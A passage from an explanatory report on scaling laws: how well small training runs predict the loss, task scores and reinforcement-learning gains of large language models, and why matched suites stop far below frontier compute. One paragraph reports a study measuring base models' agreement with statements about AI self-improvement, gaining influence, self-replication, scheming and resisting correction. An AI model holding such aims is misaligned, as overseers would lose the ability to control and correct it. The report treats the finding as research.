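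Open Athena had announced that the team would keep improving the model during training and that its forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance. If the model beats the forecast, those improvements may be the reason, so only a clear shortfall would be evidence against the scaling law.

### Earlier forecasts

OpenAI predicted a large run from small ones before Marin did. In 2023 it reported a forecast of GPT-4's loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

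OpenAI's extrapolation factor of 10,000 is far larger than Delphi's. But OpenAI announced the forecast only after it had succeeded, and its chart showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's instead of in FLOP. OpenAI disclosed neither the architecture nor the data. Outsiders have to trust that the small models shared GPT-4's recipe and that OpenAI did not choose this forecast from several.

In 2024, researchers from universities and companies published an open test of whether fitted curves hold for larger runs. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of two larger models, one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, and a heavily overtrained one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. They also predicted both models' average error across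 a set of tasks, but for this they needed runs with at least a twentieth of the larger models' compute.

Delphi therefore matched the existing record for extrapolation distance among open suites. It added a public commitment in advance and a target with more than ten times the compute.

Meta used a scaling law for a different purpose, to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Before training it, Meta did IsoFLOP runs with up to 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size at each compute budget and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 3,800. The trend gave an optimum of about 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, regards deciding how to divide compute between model size and data as the core of the subject.

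Llama 3's success is weak evidence that its trend was right. Czech and colleagues took Meta's data points from the published chart and fitted them in two ways. Meta's method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the lowest point as the best size. It overestimated the best number of tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by about 60% compared with the second method, a direct fit of the Hoffmann formula.

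Fitting a parabola causes errors because the true curve is usually lopsided. Czech and colleagues generated artificial data with no noise from the Hoffmann formula, and the method still got the scale of the best token count wrong by up to about 4%, though it got the exponent right. The much larger error on the Llama 3 data came mainly from budgets where the models tested were not centred on the best size or where the losses hardly curved. When the researchers removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed.

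But an error of 60% in the token count would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute. By the Hoffmann exponents, that waste raises the reducible loss by about 1%, or little more than 0.001 nats, so a developer could follow a badly wrong trend for model size and never notice from the final loss. Planning a run well therefore requires much less accurate extrapolation than forecasting its loss, and Llama 3 is weaker evidence for long extrapolation than its factor of 3,800 suggests.

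### Failures that small runs do not reveal

Forecasting a large run from small ones requires assuming that it will work as they did. Sometimes it doesn't, for reasons unrelated to the shape of the scaling law.

Marin ran into this problem when it scaled up a recipe from a model with 8 billion parameters, where it had worked, to one with 32 billion. Training went broadly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with many more loss spikes than before, and later became unstable. The team also had to change the batch size twice because the available hardware changed. The 8-billion model's losses did not indicate that the instability or the batch size changes would occur.

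Before launching the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial looked for faults of this kind and found several. One was an error in a distributed calculation that made the weights of the final layer collapse, in about one run in ten and on about one step in 10,000. A short run could easily finish without hitting this error, but the full run had about 390,000 steps.

Another fault concerned the learning rate for the embeddings. In a small model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOP, the largest spike in the embedding gradient (the signal used to adjust the embeddings) was about 6 times the typical value. Raising the learning rate by 20% increased the spike to 60 times the typical value, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. The original setting had looked fine but was close to the threshold where training becomes unstable. If that threshold shifts as models grow, a rule that has worked at every small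 size can suddenly fail at a large one.

A third fault appeared only in overtrained models, so a ladder of compute-optimal runs would not have revealed it. Dial found that without a small penalty to keep the model's raw output scores from growing, the loss diverged when training continued for long enough. Forecasts are therefore safest when the large run has about the same number of tokens per parameter as some of the small ones. Delphi met this condition because its largest run had 25 tokens per parameter, a ratio that IsoFLOP runs reach at every budget.

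The Hoffmann formula also assumes that every training token is new, so it predicts that adding parameters always lowers the loss. Models that see the same limited text many times can start to memorize it, and their loss on other text can then rise. A suite trained on fresh text would not show when this begins.

If engineers repair a failing run and its final loss then matches the forecast, the curve has held only for a recipe that includes the repair, and the small runs did not use that recipe.

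### Which forecasts become public

A laboratory has little reason to announce a failed prediction. It may adjust the recipe, fit a new curve and publish the version that worked, or publish nothing. The known successes could be a small and favourable part of all attempts.

Registering forecasts publicly helps because a team that has announced a number cannot quietly drop it. Marin posts its forecasts and shows its losses live, so *Meta Models* could report an average miss of 0.058 nats partway through a run. But Marin is only one project, and we can't use its record to judge how many failures go unpublished elsewhere.

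The scaling laws that Choshen and colleagues fitted to published models offer a partial check on this bias, since nobody had picked those models because their forecasts succeeded. Even when the earliest checkpoints were left out of the fits, the error in predicting the largest model was 4 to 10% for some families.

The best of those figures is 20 times Delphi's error of 0.2%. Much of the difference must come from design. Delphi has 81 small runs, a tuned rule for its settings and a schedule that every run completes, while most published families have only a few sizes. Selection may also account for some of the difference. Anyone fitting a curve to an ordinary product family should expect errors closer to those of Choshen and colleagues than to Marin's.

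### From 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP

Frontier runs use about a thousand times as much compute as Delphi's largest run. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is not much larger than the one Marin has already extrapolated across. Marin fitted its curve to runs spanning two orders of magnitude of compute and used it to predict the result of a run two and a half orders beyond them. A new fit that included the seven larger runs would span four and a half orders of magnitude, and the frontier would be three orders beyond that range.

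The larger runs also narrow the choice of irreducible loss, E. In the table of three curves, changing E moves the loss at 10^26 FLOP about twice as far as the loss at 10^23. If the law is right to within 0.02 nats at 10^23, an error in E could still make the forecast wrong by about 0.04 nats at 10^26. The Hoffmann formula predicts a fall of 0.21 nats between those budgets. Researchers could thus use a forecast for Delphi's recipe to tell clearly whether returns had continued or stopped, but they would struggle to detect a fall that was only a tenth or a fifth smaller than predicted.

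This extrapolation assumes that the curve keeps its form. The data up to 10^23 FLOP cannot rule out a bend at 10^25, just as the runs up to 3 × 10^20 could not have ruled one out at 10^22. Because no bend appeared over the range tested, one is unlikely in the next power of ten, and GPT-4's loss is some evidence that at least one recipe followed its curve further than that. By the third power of ten beyond the data, the prediction rests mainly on the assumption that nothing new will change the curve.

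Practical obstacles probably matter more than a change in the scaling law. At 25 tokens per parameter, Delphi's recipe would need about 800 billion parameters, all active on every token, and 20 trillion tokens. Its learning-rate rule would have to work on a model more than 30 times the size of the largest one tested. Marin's move from 8 to 32 billion parameters shows that a fourfold increase in size can destabilize a recipe.

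No one is likely to run this test, because better recipes appear faster than old ones can be scaled up. Hall credits the 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a theoretical 6.7-fold speed-up over Delphi's recipe, or 3.6-fold on the chips that Marin used. A laboratory with a thousand times Delphi's compute would start from the newer recipe and fit a new curve to it. Delphi provides evidence that such a curve can be trusted when extrapolated over a few hundredfold in compute, if the team has tuned its small runs carefully, but Delphi's constants do not carry over to the new recipe.

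## Does lower loss bring matching gains on tasks?

Marin's forecasts are mainly about loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Most people want a model to answer questions, write programs or do other work, so the value of lower loss depends on how much it improves performance on those tasks. Task scores often stay near chance at first, then rise quickly and level off, even while loss falls steadily.

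### Why scores jump while loss falls evenly

A long calculation might have ten steps, with a mistake in any one of them spoiling the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^10. The table shows how this probability changes as p rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Success per step | Loss per step (nats) | Success on the whole task |
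|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |

Success per step rises by less than a third, while success on the whole task rises twelvefold. If p is the success rate per step, the loss per step is −ln p. The whole-task success rate is therefore e^(−10 × loss per step), which doubles each time the loss per step falls by 0.069 nats. On a test of 50 problems, the top-row model would solve one or two, which is hard to distinguish from luck, and the bottom-row model would solve about 17.

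On such a task, scale can bring growing gains even while its effect on loss shrinks. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss per step by 30%, the rate at which reducible loss shrinks in the Hoffmann formula. Successive tenfold increases then raise the whole-task success rate from 2.8% to 8, 17, 29, 42 and 55%. The gain from each increase grows from 5 percentage points to 13 before it starts to shrink. Ord's argument that smooth returns are poor is therefore weakest for tasks that models are only beginning to manage.

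In real tasks, unlike the example, a model can notice a mistake and correct it. A model that fails at one step will also probably fail at similar ones, so its mistakes cluster. Both effects raise the whole-task success rate above p^10 and make the jump less steep.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model usually picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. If its most probable wrong option has 30%, raising the right option from 10% to 29% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 31% makes the answer correct. Until many questions are close to this threshold, a model scores about 25% on a test with four options. The score flattens again near the maximum, where few questions are left to get right.

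A hard metric counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. A soft metric, such as the average probability of the right answer, also reflects improvements too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. However, a model that has only learned the vocabulary of a subject may give more probability to both the right and the wrong answers. *DataDecide* therefore compares several soft metrics, including the probability of the right answer alone and its share of the total probability given to all the options.

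Researchers debated these effects in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models scored near chance and large ones suddenly did well, which implied that the ability could not be predicted from small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that changing the metric removes some jumps but not all. Ruan and colleagues used enough models to fill the gaps between sizes and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

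### The OLMo task ladder

If scores follow smooth curves, researchers should be able to use small models to forecast how large ones will score on individual tasks. The Allen Institute tested this on OLMo 2. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings) and four amounts of data (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter).

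The targets were two OLMo 2 models at the end of their main pretraining stage, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. By the 6ND rule, the larger target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

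The method has two steps. The first predicts a task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the text of the right answer, divided by the length of that text in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann formula to this quantity for each task. The second step turns task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants fitted separately for each task.

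The second fit used about 1,400 points because it included intermediate checkpoints from the ladder runs as well as the finished models. Bhagia and colleagues also added an artificial point at which zero loss gives perfect accuracy. On some tasks the ladder models were too weak to show the upper part of the curve, so the forecast for those tasks relies partly on this assumption.

For both targets, predicted accuracy was within 2 points of actual accuracy on four tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). The other four were harder to predict, with an average error of 6.9 points in the first version of the paper. The later version instead gives average errors over all eight tasks, 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. These figures are compatible with the first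 version's if the error on the four more predictable tasks averaged about 1 point.

For the 7-billion model, the later version also gives the error at each stage, as a percentage of the true value.

| Task | Error in task loss | Error in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% |
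| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% |

A good forecast of loss did not guarantee a good forecast of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was almost right, but the predicted accuracy was off by more than a tenth. That test has only 500 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about 2 points. On CommonsenseQA, the large error in predicted loss affected the accuracy forecast much less, as happens where accuracy changes little with loss.

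The large models beat their forecasts on the two ARC tests of school science questions, so the ladder had understated the returns to scale there. A developer can partly anticipate such errors, because the tasks whose loss fluctuated most over the last ten checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter ladder model also had the largest errors in the second step (a correlation of 0.82).

The test format limits what these results show about larger models. Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer option by the probability the model assigned to its text. The more common format lists the options in the prompt and has the model answer with a letter, but models can't handle this format until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models would have scored only at chance.

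### Choosing training data with small models

A developer choosing between two training datasets needs to know which will produce the better large model, and the exact scores matter less. *DataDecide* tests how well small models predict which dataset that will be. The suite has 1,050 models, with three random seeds for each combination of corpus and size. All three runs of the largest size were trained to completion, but the second and third runs of the smaller sizes stopped after using a quarter of the largest size's compute.

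The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. In about 80% of these pairs, the corpus that gave the higher score at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and each small model took about a fortieth of the compute of a large one.

*DataDecide* also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. In principle, a fitted curve can show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. But the ranking's high success rate implies that such reversals affected relatively few decisions. The fitted curves often crossed, and it was hard to tell real crossings from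 noise.

Fitting a curve also requires training models of several sizes, and extrapolating it can magnify random errors in their scores. Even at 1 billion parameters, the scores of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks for some corpora. Ranking the corpora at one size avoids the extrapolation, and anything that lowers the scores of all the small models equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling laws might do better across a larger gap in model size, where more corpora can change rank.

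Soft metrics made the small models much more informative. When small models were scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer instead of by accuracy, decisions on five benchmarks were more than 80% correct using 0.01% of the large models' compute. Decisions on HumanEval and MBPP, two programming tests, went from almost useless to about 80% correct. The soft metric did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests, and accuracy was often the better guide for models close to the target size.

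These results are useful for choosing data but provide little evidence about returns to scale. A method could rank all 25 corpora correctly and still misjudge how much each model will improve by 10 points.

### How many tasks scale predictably?

The strongest evidence against smooth gains on tasks comes from Lourie and colleagues, who reanalyzed the open 2024 collection whose makers had forecast average task error. They examined each task separately and found that, after a simple transformation of the loss, performance closely followed a straight line on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell as loss improved, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

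The 39% figure depends on a strict standard. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular even if an S-shaped curve fits it well, because the curve is hard to predict from results below the jump. Still, some scores on established tests get worse or show no trend as loss falls, which is evidence against expecting every drop in loss to improve task performance.

A few months later, researchers at Apple came to a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training compute, without going through loss. At 20 tokens per parameter they used the formula

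−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The ten-step task obeys the same formula if its loss per step is a power law in compute. The formula implies that a given multiplication of compute brings the largest gain when Q is near 37%, which is a raw score of about 53% on a test with four options. Above that level, gains shrink even if nothing has gone wrong.

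Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a comparison with two-step methods, the direct formula's error averaged 1.5 points and theirs averaged 4.4 to 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

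Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in a single step from model size and tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. But they extrapolated up to 200-fold in compute, mixed different ratios of tokens to parameters and included models that scored close to chance. Krajewski and colleagues fixed the ratio, extrapolated much less far and dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so neither result shows that one approach is better in general.

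The same differences explain part of the conflict with Lourie and colleagues. Removing near-chance runs excludes the flat stretch where scores are noisy and the formula fits badly. This is sensible for a developer whose small models already show some ability, but it doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task.

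Gains on tasks also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, scores on general questions still rose smoothly, but scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. Adding compute to that recipe would show no gain in mathematics, and the remedy would be different data.

Even small changes in the test can alter the trend, and so can the range of loss the models cover. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both the 2024 collection and DataDecide. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the 2024 collection but improved cleanly in DataDecide, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend across the 2024 models but not in DataDecide, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

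Held and colleagues attribute most such conflicts to the format of the prompt and the choice of metric. They scored MMLU in three ways and measured how much of the variation in loss on its answers scale could explain:

- Without listing the options, using the probability of each answer's text: scale explained 68% of the variation, but the highest accuracy was only 57.7%.
- With the options listed, using the probability of the answer's letter: scale explained 28%, and the highest accuracy was 82.0%.
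- With the options listed, using the probability of the letter and the text together: scale explained 61%, and the highest accuracy was 81.3%.

Models thus show the most ability in the usual letter format, but that format hides most of the trend. With the third format, Held and colleagues could predict loss on MMLU from compute and then accuracy from loss, including for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models left out of the fit. This shows that MMLU can be made predictable, but not that a better prompt would make every irregular task predictable.

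#### What an average loss leaves out

Two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, improved along the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the order of the two corpora reversed.

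This is less of a problem within a matched suite. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. If so, a lower loss in a matched suite does mean a more capable model, though how much more capable remains uncertain.

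Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) show how much information the average loss discards in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a small neural network on DataDecide runs to forecast 66 task scores, using the scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, even though they gave that curve the true future loss.

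A version of the network with no information about loss also beat the curve on most of the standard tests. On MMLU, for instance, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the curve. Early scores on a task therefore predicted later ones better than the exact average loss did. The curve did worse partly because a single curve was fitted to models trained on 24 different corpora, so it would probably do better within one matched suite.

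### Returns differ by subject and by model family

To measure the gaps that an average curve hides, Held and colleagues use relative scaling laws, which track the ratio between the errors on two kinds of text:

G(C) = γ C^Δβ.

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the rates at which the two errors fall. As compute grows, the kind of text in the numerator catches up if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if Δβ is positive, even though its own error is still falling.

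For models trained on the mixture of real and rewritten web pages, the gap in MMLU loss between humanities questions and science and mathematics questions almost vanished with scale. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, loss fell from 3.16 to about 1.61 bits per byte on humanities questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions. A developer who tested only small models might have concluded that the recipe was unsuited to the humanities.

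Models improved on every variety of English as compute grew, but at different rates. Each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the gap between Canadian and US English by 0.3 to 0.5% and widened the gap between Nigerian and US English by 0.3 to 0.8%. Across ten varieties, returns were higher for those with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected (a correlation of at least 0.82). Increasing only model size shifted the gaps, while adding only training text barely changed them.

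Held and colleagues also measured how readily the models agreed with statements describing risky behaviour by an AI. Agreement rose with scale for statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, but stayed flat or fell for those about scheming and resisting correction. These were base models completing written questions, so the result is weak evidence about how a deployed system would act.

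Ruan and colleagues extracted a general measure of capability from the scores of 77 base models in 21 families on eight benchmarks. The measure is a weighted sum of the scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family, it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the rise is much steeper in some families than in others.

| Family | Gain in general capability per tenfold compute |
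|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.38 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| Pythia | 0.17 |
| OPT | 0.13 |

Extra compute appears to have improved task performance three times as much in Llama 2 as in Pythia. Better data and training probably account for some of this difference, but the families also cover different ranges of compute. Their slopes are comparable only where those ranges overlap, and the smallest Llama 2 model used more compute than the largest Pythia model. GSM8K has the greatest weight in the performance measure, and small models can solve hardly any of its problems, so Pythia's slope comes from a range in which GSM8K scores barely change.

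Ruan and colleagues call their approach observational because it uses models that others have already trained. It can relate one ability to another across families without data on their training compute. Like other comparisons between families, though, it can't show what caused a family's slope.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

Nearly all this evidence concerns base models on short tests, mostly multiple choice. Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn such models into agents that carry out long tasks, where small differences in reliability matter far more. If a task has 100 independent steps and every step must be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. On a test of single steps, the two would differ by less than one percentage point.

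There is some evidence that short tests can predict how well agents perform. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability was especially important to the prediction. But the prediction used GPT-4's scores on other benchmarks rather than its training compute, and the agent tasks were much easier than the day-long software jobs that agents now often finish.

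A matched-size test of reinforcement learning comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, who applied the same procedure to seven Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each on about 50,000 mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on 500 similar problems. They described the error rate L by

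log L = −k(N) log C + E(N),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The larger k is, the faster a model learns. For example, if k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the error rate by 21%.

Larger models started with lower error rates and also learned faster, both for a given amount of compute and for a given number of problems. This supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining provides. The advantage has limits, which Tan and colleagues describe with

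k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

A model of size N₀ learns at 50% of the maximum rate, a model four times as large learns at 80%, and a model sixteen times as large learns at 94%. Above 32 billion parameters, k increased only slightly. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model at first because it could take more training steps.

Only one Qwen model is larger than 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for flattening depends heavily on that one size. Tan and colleagues obtained a similar fit with four Llama models, but that series jumps from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so it can't show where the flattening begins. The starting points are also not fully matched, because Qwen 2.5's token counts are undisclosed and the two smallest Llama models were made using pruning and distillation.

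The gains were also narrow. Models of every size improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition questions, but programming and science scores hardly changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A steep curve for the trained skill is therefore poor evidence of broad returns. Reusing the training problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, though the model began to overfit at 100 repetitions, so a shortage of problems is not an obvious explanation for the flattening.

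The choice of metric matters in reinforcement learning too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents of many sizes to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because the points a game awards do not rise evenly with skill. The researchers therefore had every pair of agents play the same set of levels, recorded which agent scored higher on each, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess.

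The ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would win about 80% of comparisons in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The trend held at up to 100 times the compute used in most of the runs it was fitted to. But in Craftax the best model size briefly shrank as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

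The same approach could work for language agents, since two models' attempts at a long task can be compared even when both fail. Developers have already applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to Delphi's 25-billion-parameter model. Repeating this on the smaller Delphi models would show how its benefits change with scale, without the mismatched pretraining that complicates the Qwen and Llama results.

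## Why the suites stop far below frontier compute

Nobody has published a matched suite that extends to frontier compute, though it would be the most direct test of whether returns to scale continue. Cost is part of the reason, but the companies that could easily afford such a suite have little use for it. Open text also starts to run short above about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How large the gap is

The table lists the largest run in several suites and families, and how many times as much compute a run of 10^26 FLOP would take.

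| Largest run | Sizes in the series | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoFLOP suite of Held and colleagues | 85 designs per corpus | 10^20 | 1,000,000 |
| DataDecide, 1B | 14 | 6 × 10^20 | 170,000 |
| Pythia-12B | 8 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 4,500 |
| Delphi, 25B | Several per budget | 10^23 | 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |

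The suites with the most model sizes stop at the lowest compute. Delphi reaches higher than most, but it has 81 runs up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and only seven above that. Its largest run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Llama 3.1 comes close to 10^26 FLOP but has only three sizes, too few to test a scaling curve. Many models used between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, but hardly any belong to a series that could test one.

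Frontier compute is uncertain because the leading laboratories rarely disclose it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By that estimate, the run used 5,000 times as much compute as Delphi. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Anthropic's models may be much closer to the suites in compute. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outside estimates were usually too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

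*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure also includes reinforcement learning. Pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, but Epoch AI points out that later stages can now use a lot too. If a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total and half of that went to reinforcement learning, its pretraining would have used 300 times as much compute as Delphi's largest run. Marin has already forecast successfully across a gap that large.

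"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but halved the estimate of the hardware involved after the statement. Nesov's estimates rely partly on Anthropic's prices for using its models, so an error of a few-fold is unsurprising.

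### What a longer ladder would cost

Suppose an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^23 FLOP then takes 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

Recent runs suggest that the H100 cost estimate is too low. The start-up Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports training two models on newer GB200 chips, one with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP for about $0.5 million and one with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP for about $4 million. The H100 calculation gives $0.2 million and $2.3 million for these runs. At Magic's rates, 10^26 FLOP would cost between $245 million and $316 million.

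The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, provides a second check. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips. The run used at most 4.1 million chip-hours for about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The H100 calculation gives only 2.3 million hours for the same compute, even though GB300 chips are newer and faster. A realistic price for 10^26 FLOP is therefore probably closer to $300 million than to $140 million, not counting failed runs.

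The smaller models in a ladder add little to this cost. If each model uses a tenth of the compute of the next larger one, all the smaller models together use 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + ..., or about 11% of the largest model's compute. At the H100 rate, a ladder up to 10^26 FLOP would cost $155 million, including $140 million for the largest model. Training that model three times to measure random variation would raise the total to about $430 million. Marin faced the same trade-off at a smaller scale and repeated every test run except the largest.

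Time is an obstacle too. On as many chips as Reflection used for Beam, 69 million chip-hours would take more than 15 months.

Shorter ladders cost much less. At the H100 rate, a ladder that ends at 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.5 million, and one that ends at 10^25 costs about $15 million. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, shows that an open project can train a model at this scale. Cost therefore explains the lack of an open suite at 10^26 better than the lack of one at 10^24.

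Cost also doesn't explain why the leading laboratories have not published such a suite. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $300 million run would have cost about 3% of that.

### What commercial developers need instead

Companies overtrain their models to save on running costs, because generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter.

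By the Hoffmann formula, the best dense model for 10^24 FLOP has 41 billion parameters and trains on 4.0 trillion tokens. At this scale, the formula gives a larger training set than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 9.8 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21% more compute. It needs half the compute to generate each token, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 5 trillion tokens of use.

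The best amount of overtraining depends on how much use a company expects, and a small, cheap model usually gets more use than a large one. A sensible product range therefore has a different ratio of tokens to parameters at each size. Distilling the small models from the largest improves them but means they are no longer independent tests of scale. A compute-optimal series would give the company several models that cost more to run and don't fill a gap in its product range.

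Large pretrained models have also been commercially risky. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people found it disappointing. Josh You told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The comparison is poor evidence about returns to scale because the two companies used different recipes, but it would make a company hesitate before another very large run.

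Recipes also change too quickly for a company to finish a long ladder with one of them. Magic has described four generations of its own:

| Recipe | Date | Compute of largest run (FLOP) | Compute efficiency relative to the previous recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | Late 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | – |
| V3 | Early 2026 | 3.85 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| V4 | July 2026 | 1.91 × 10^24 | 11 |
| V5 | September 2026 | 1.63 × 10^24 | 24 |

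Magic estimates that V5 is about 500 times as compute-efficient as V2 and 24 times as compute-efficient as V4. The company measured these gains on test sets it chose, and they reflect its focus on code and research. But even if the gain from V4 to V5 was only fivefold, it came within two months and needed no larger run. Extending V4 by a factor of ten would have cost Magic tens of millions of dollars and produced a curve for a recipe it was about to drop.

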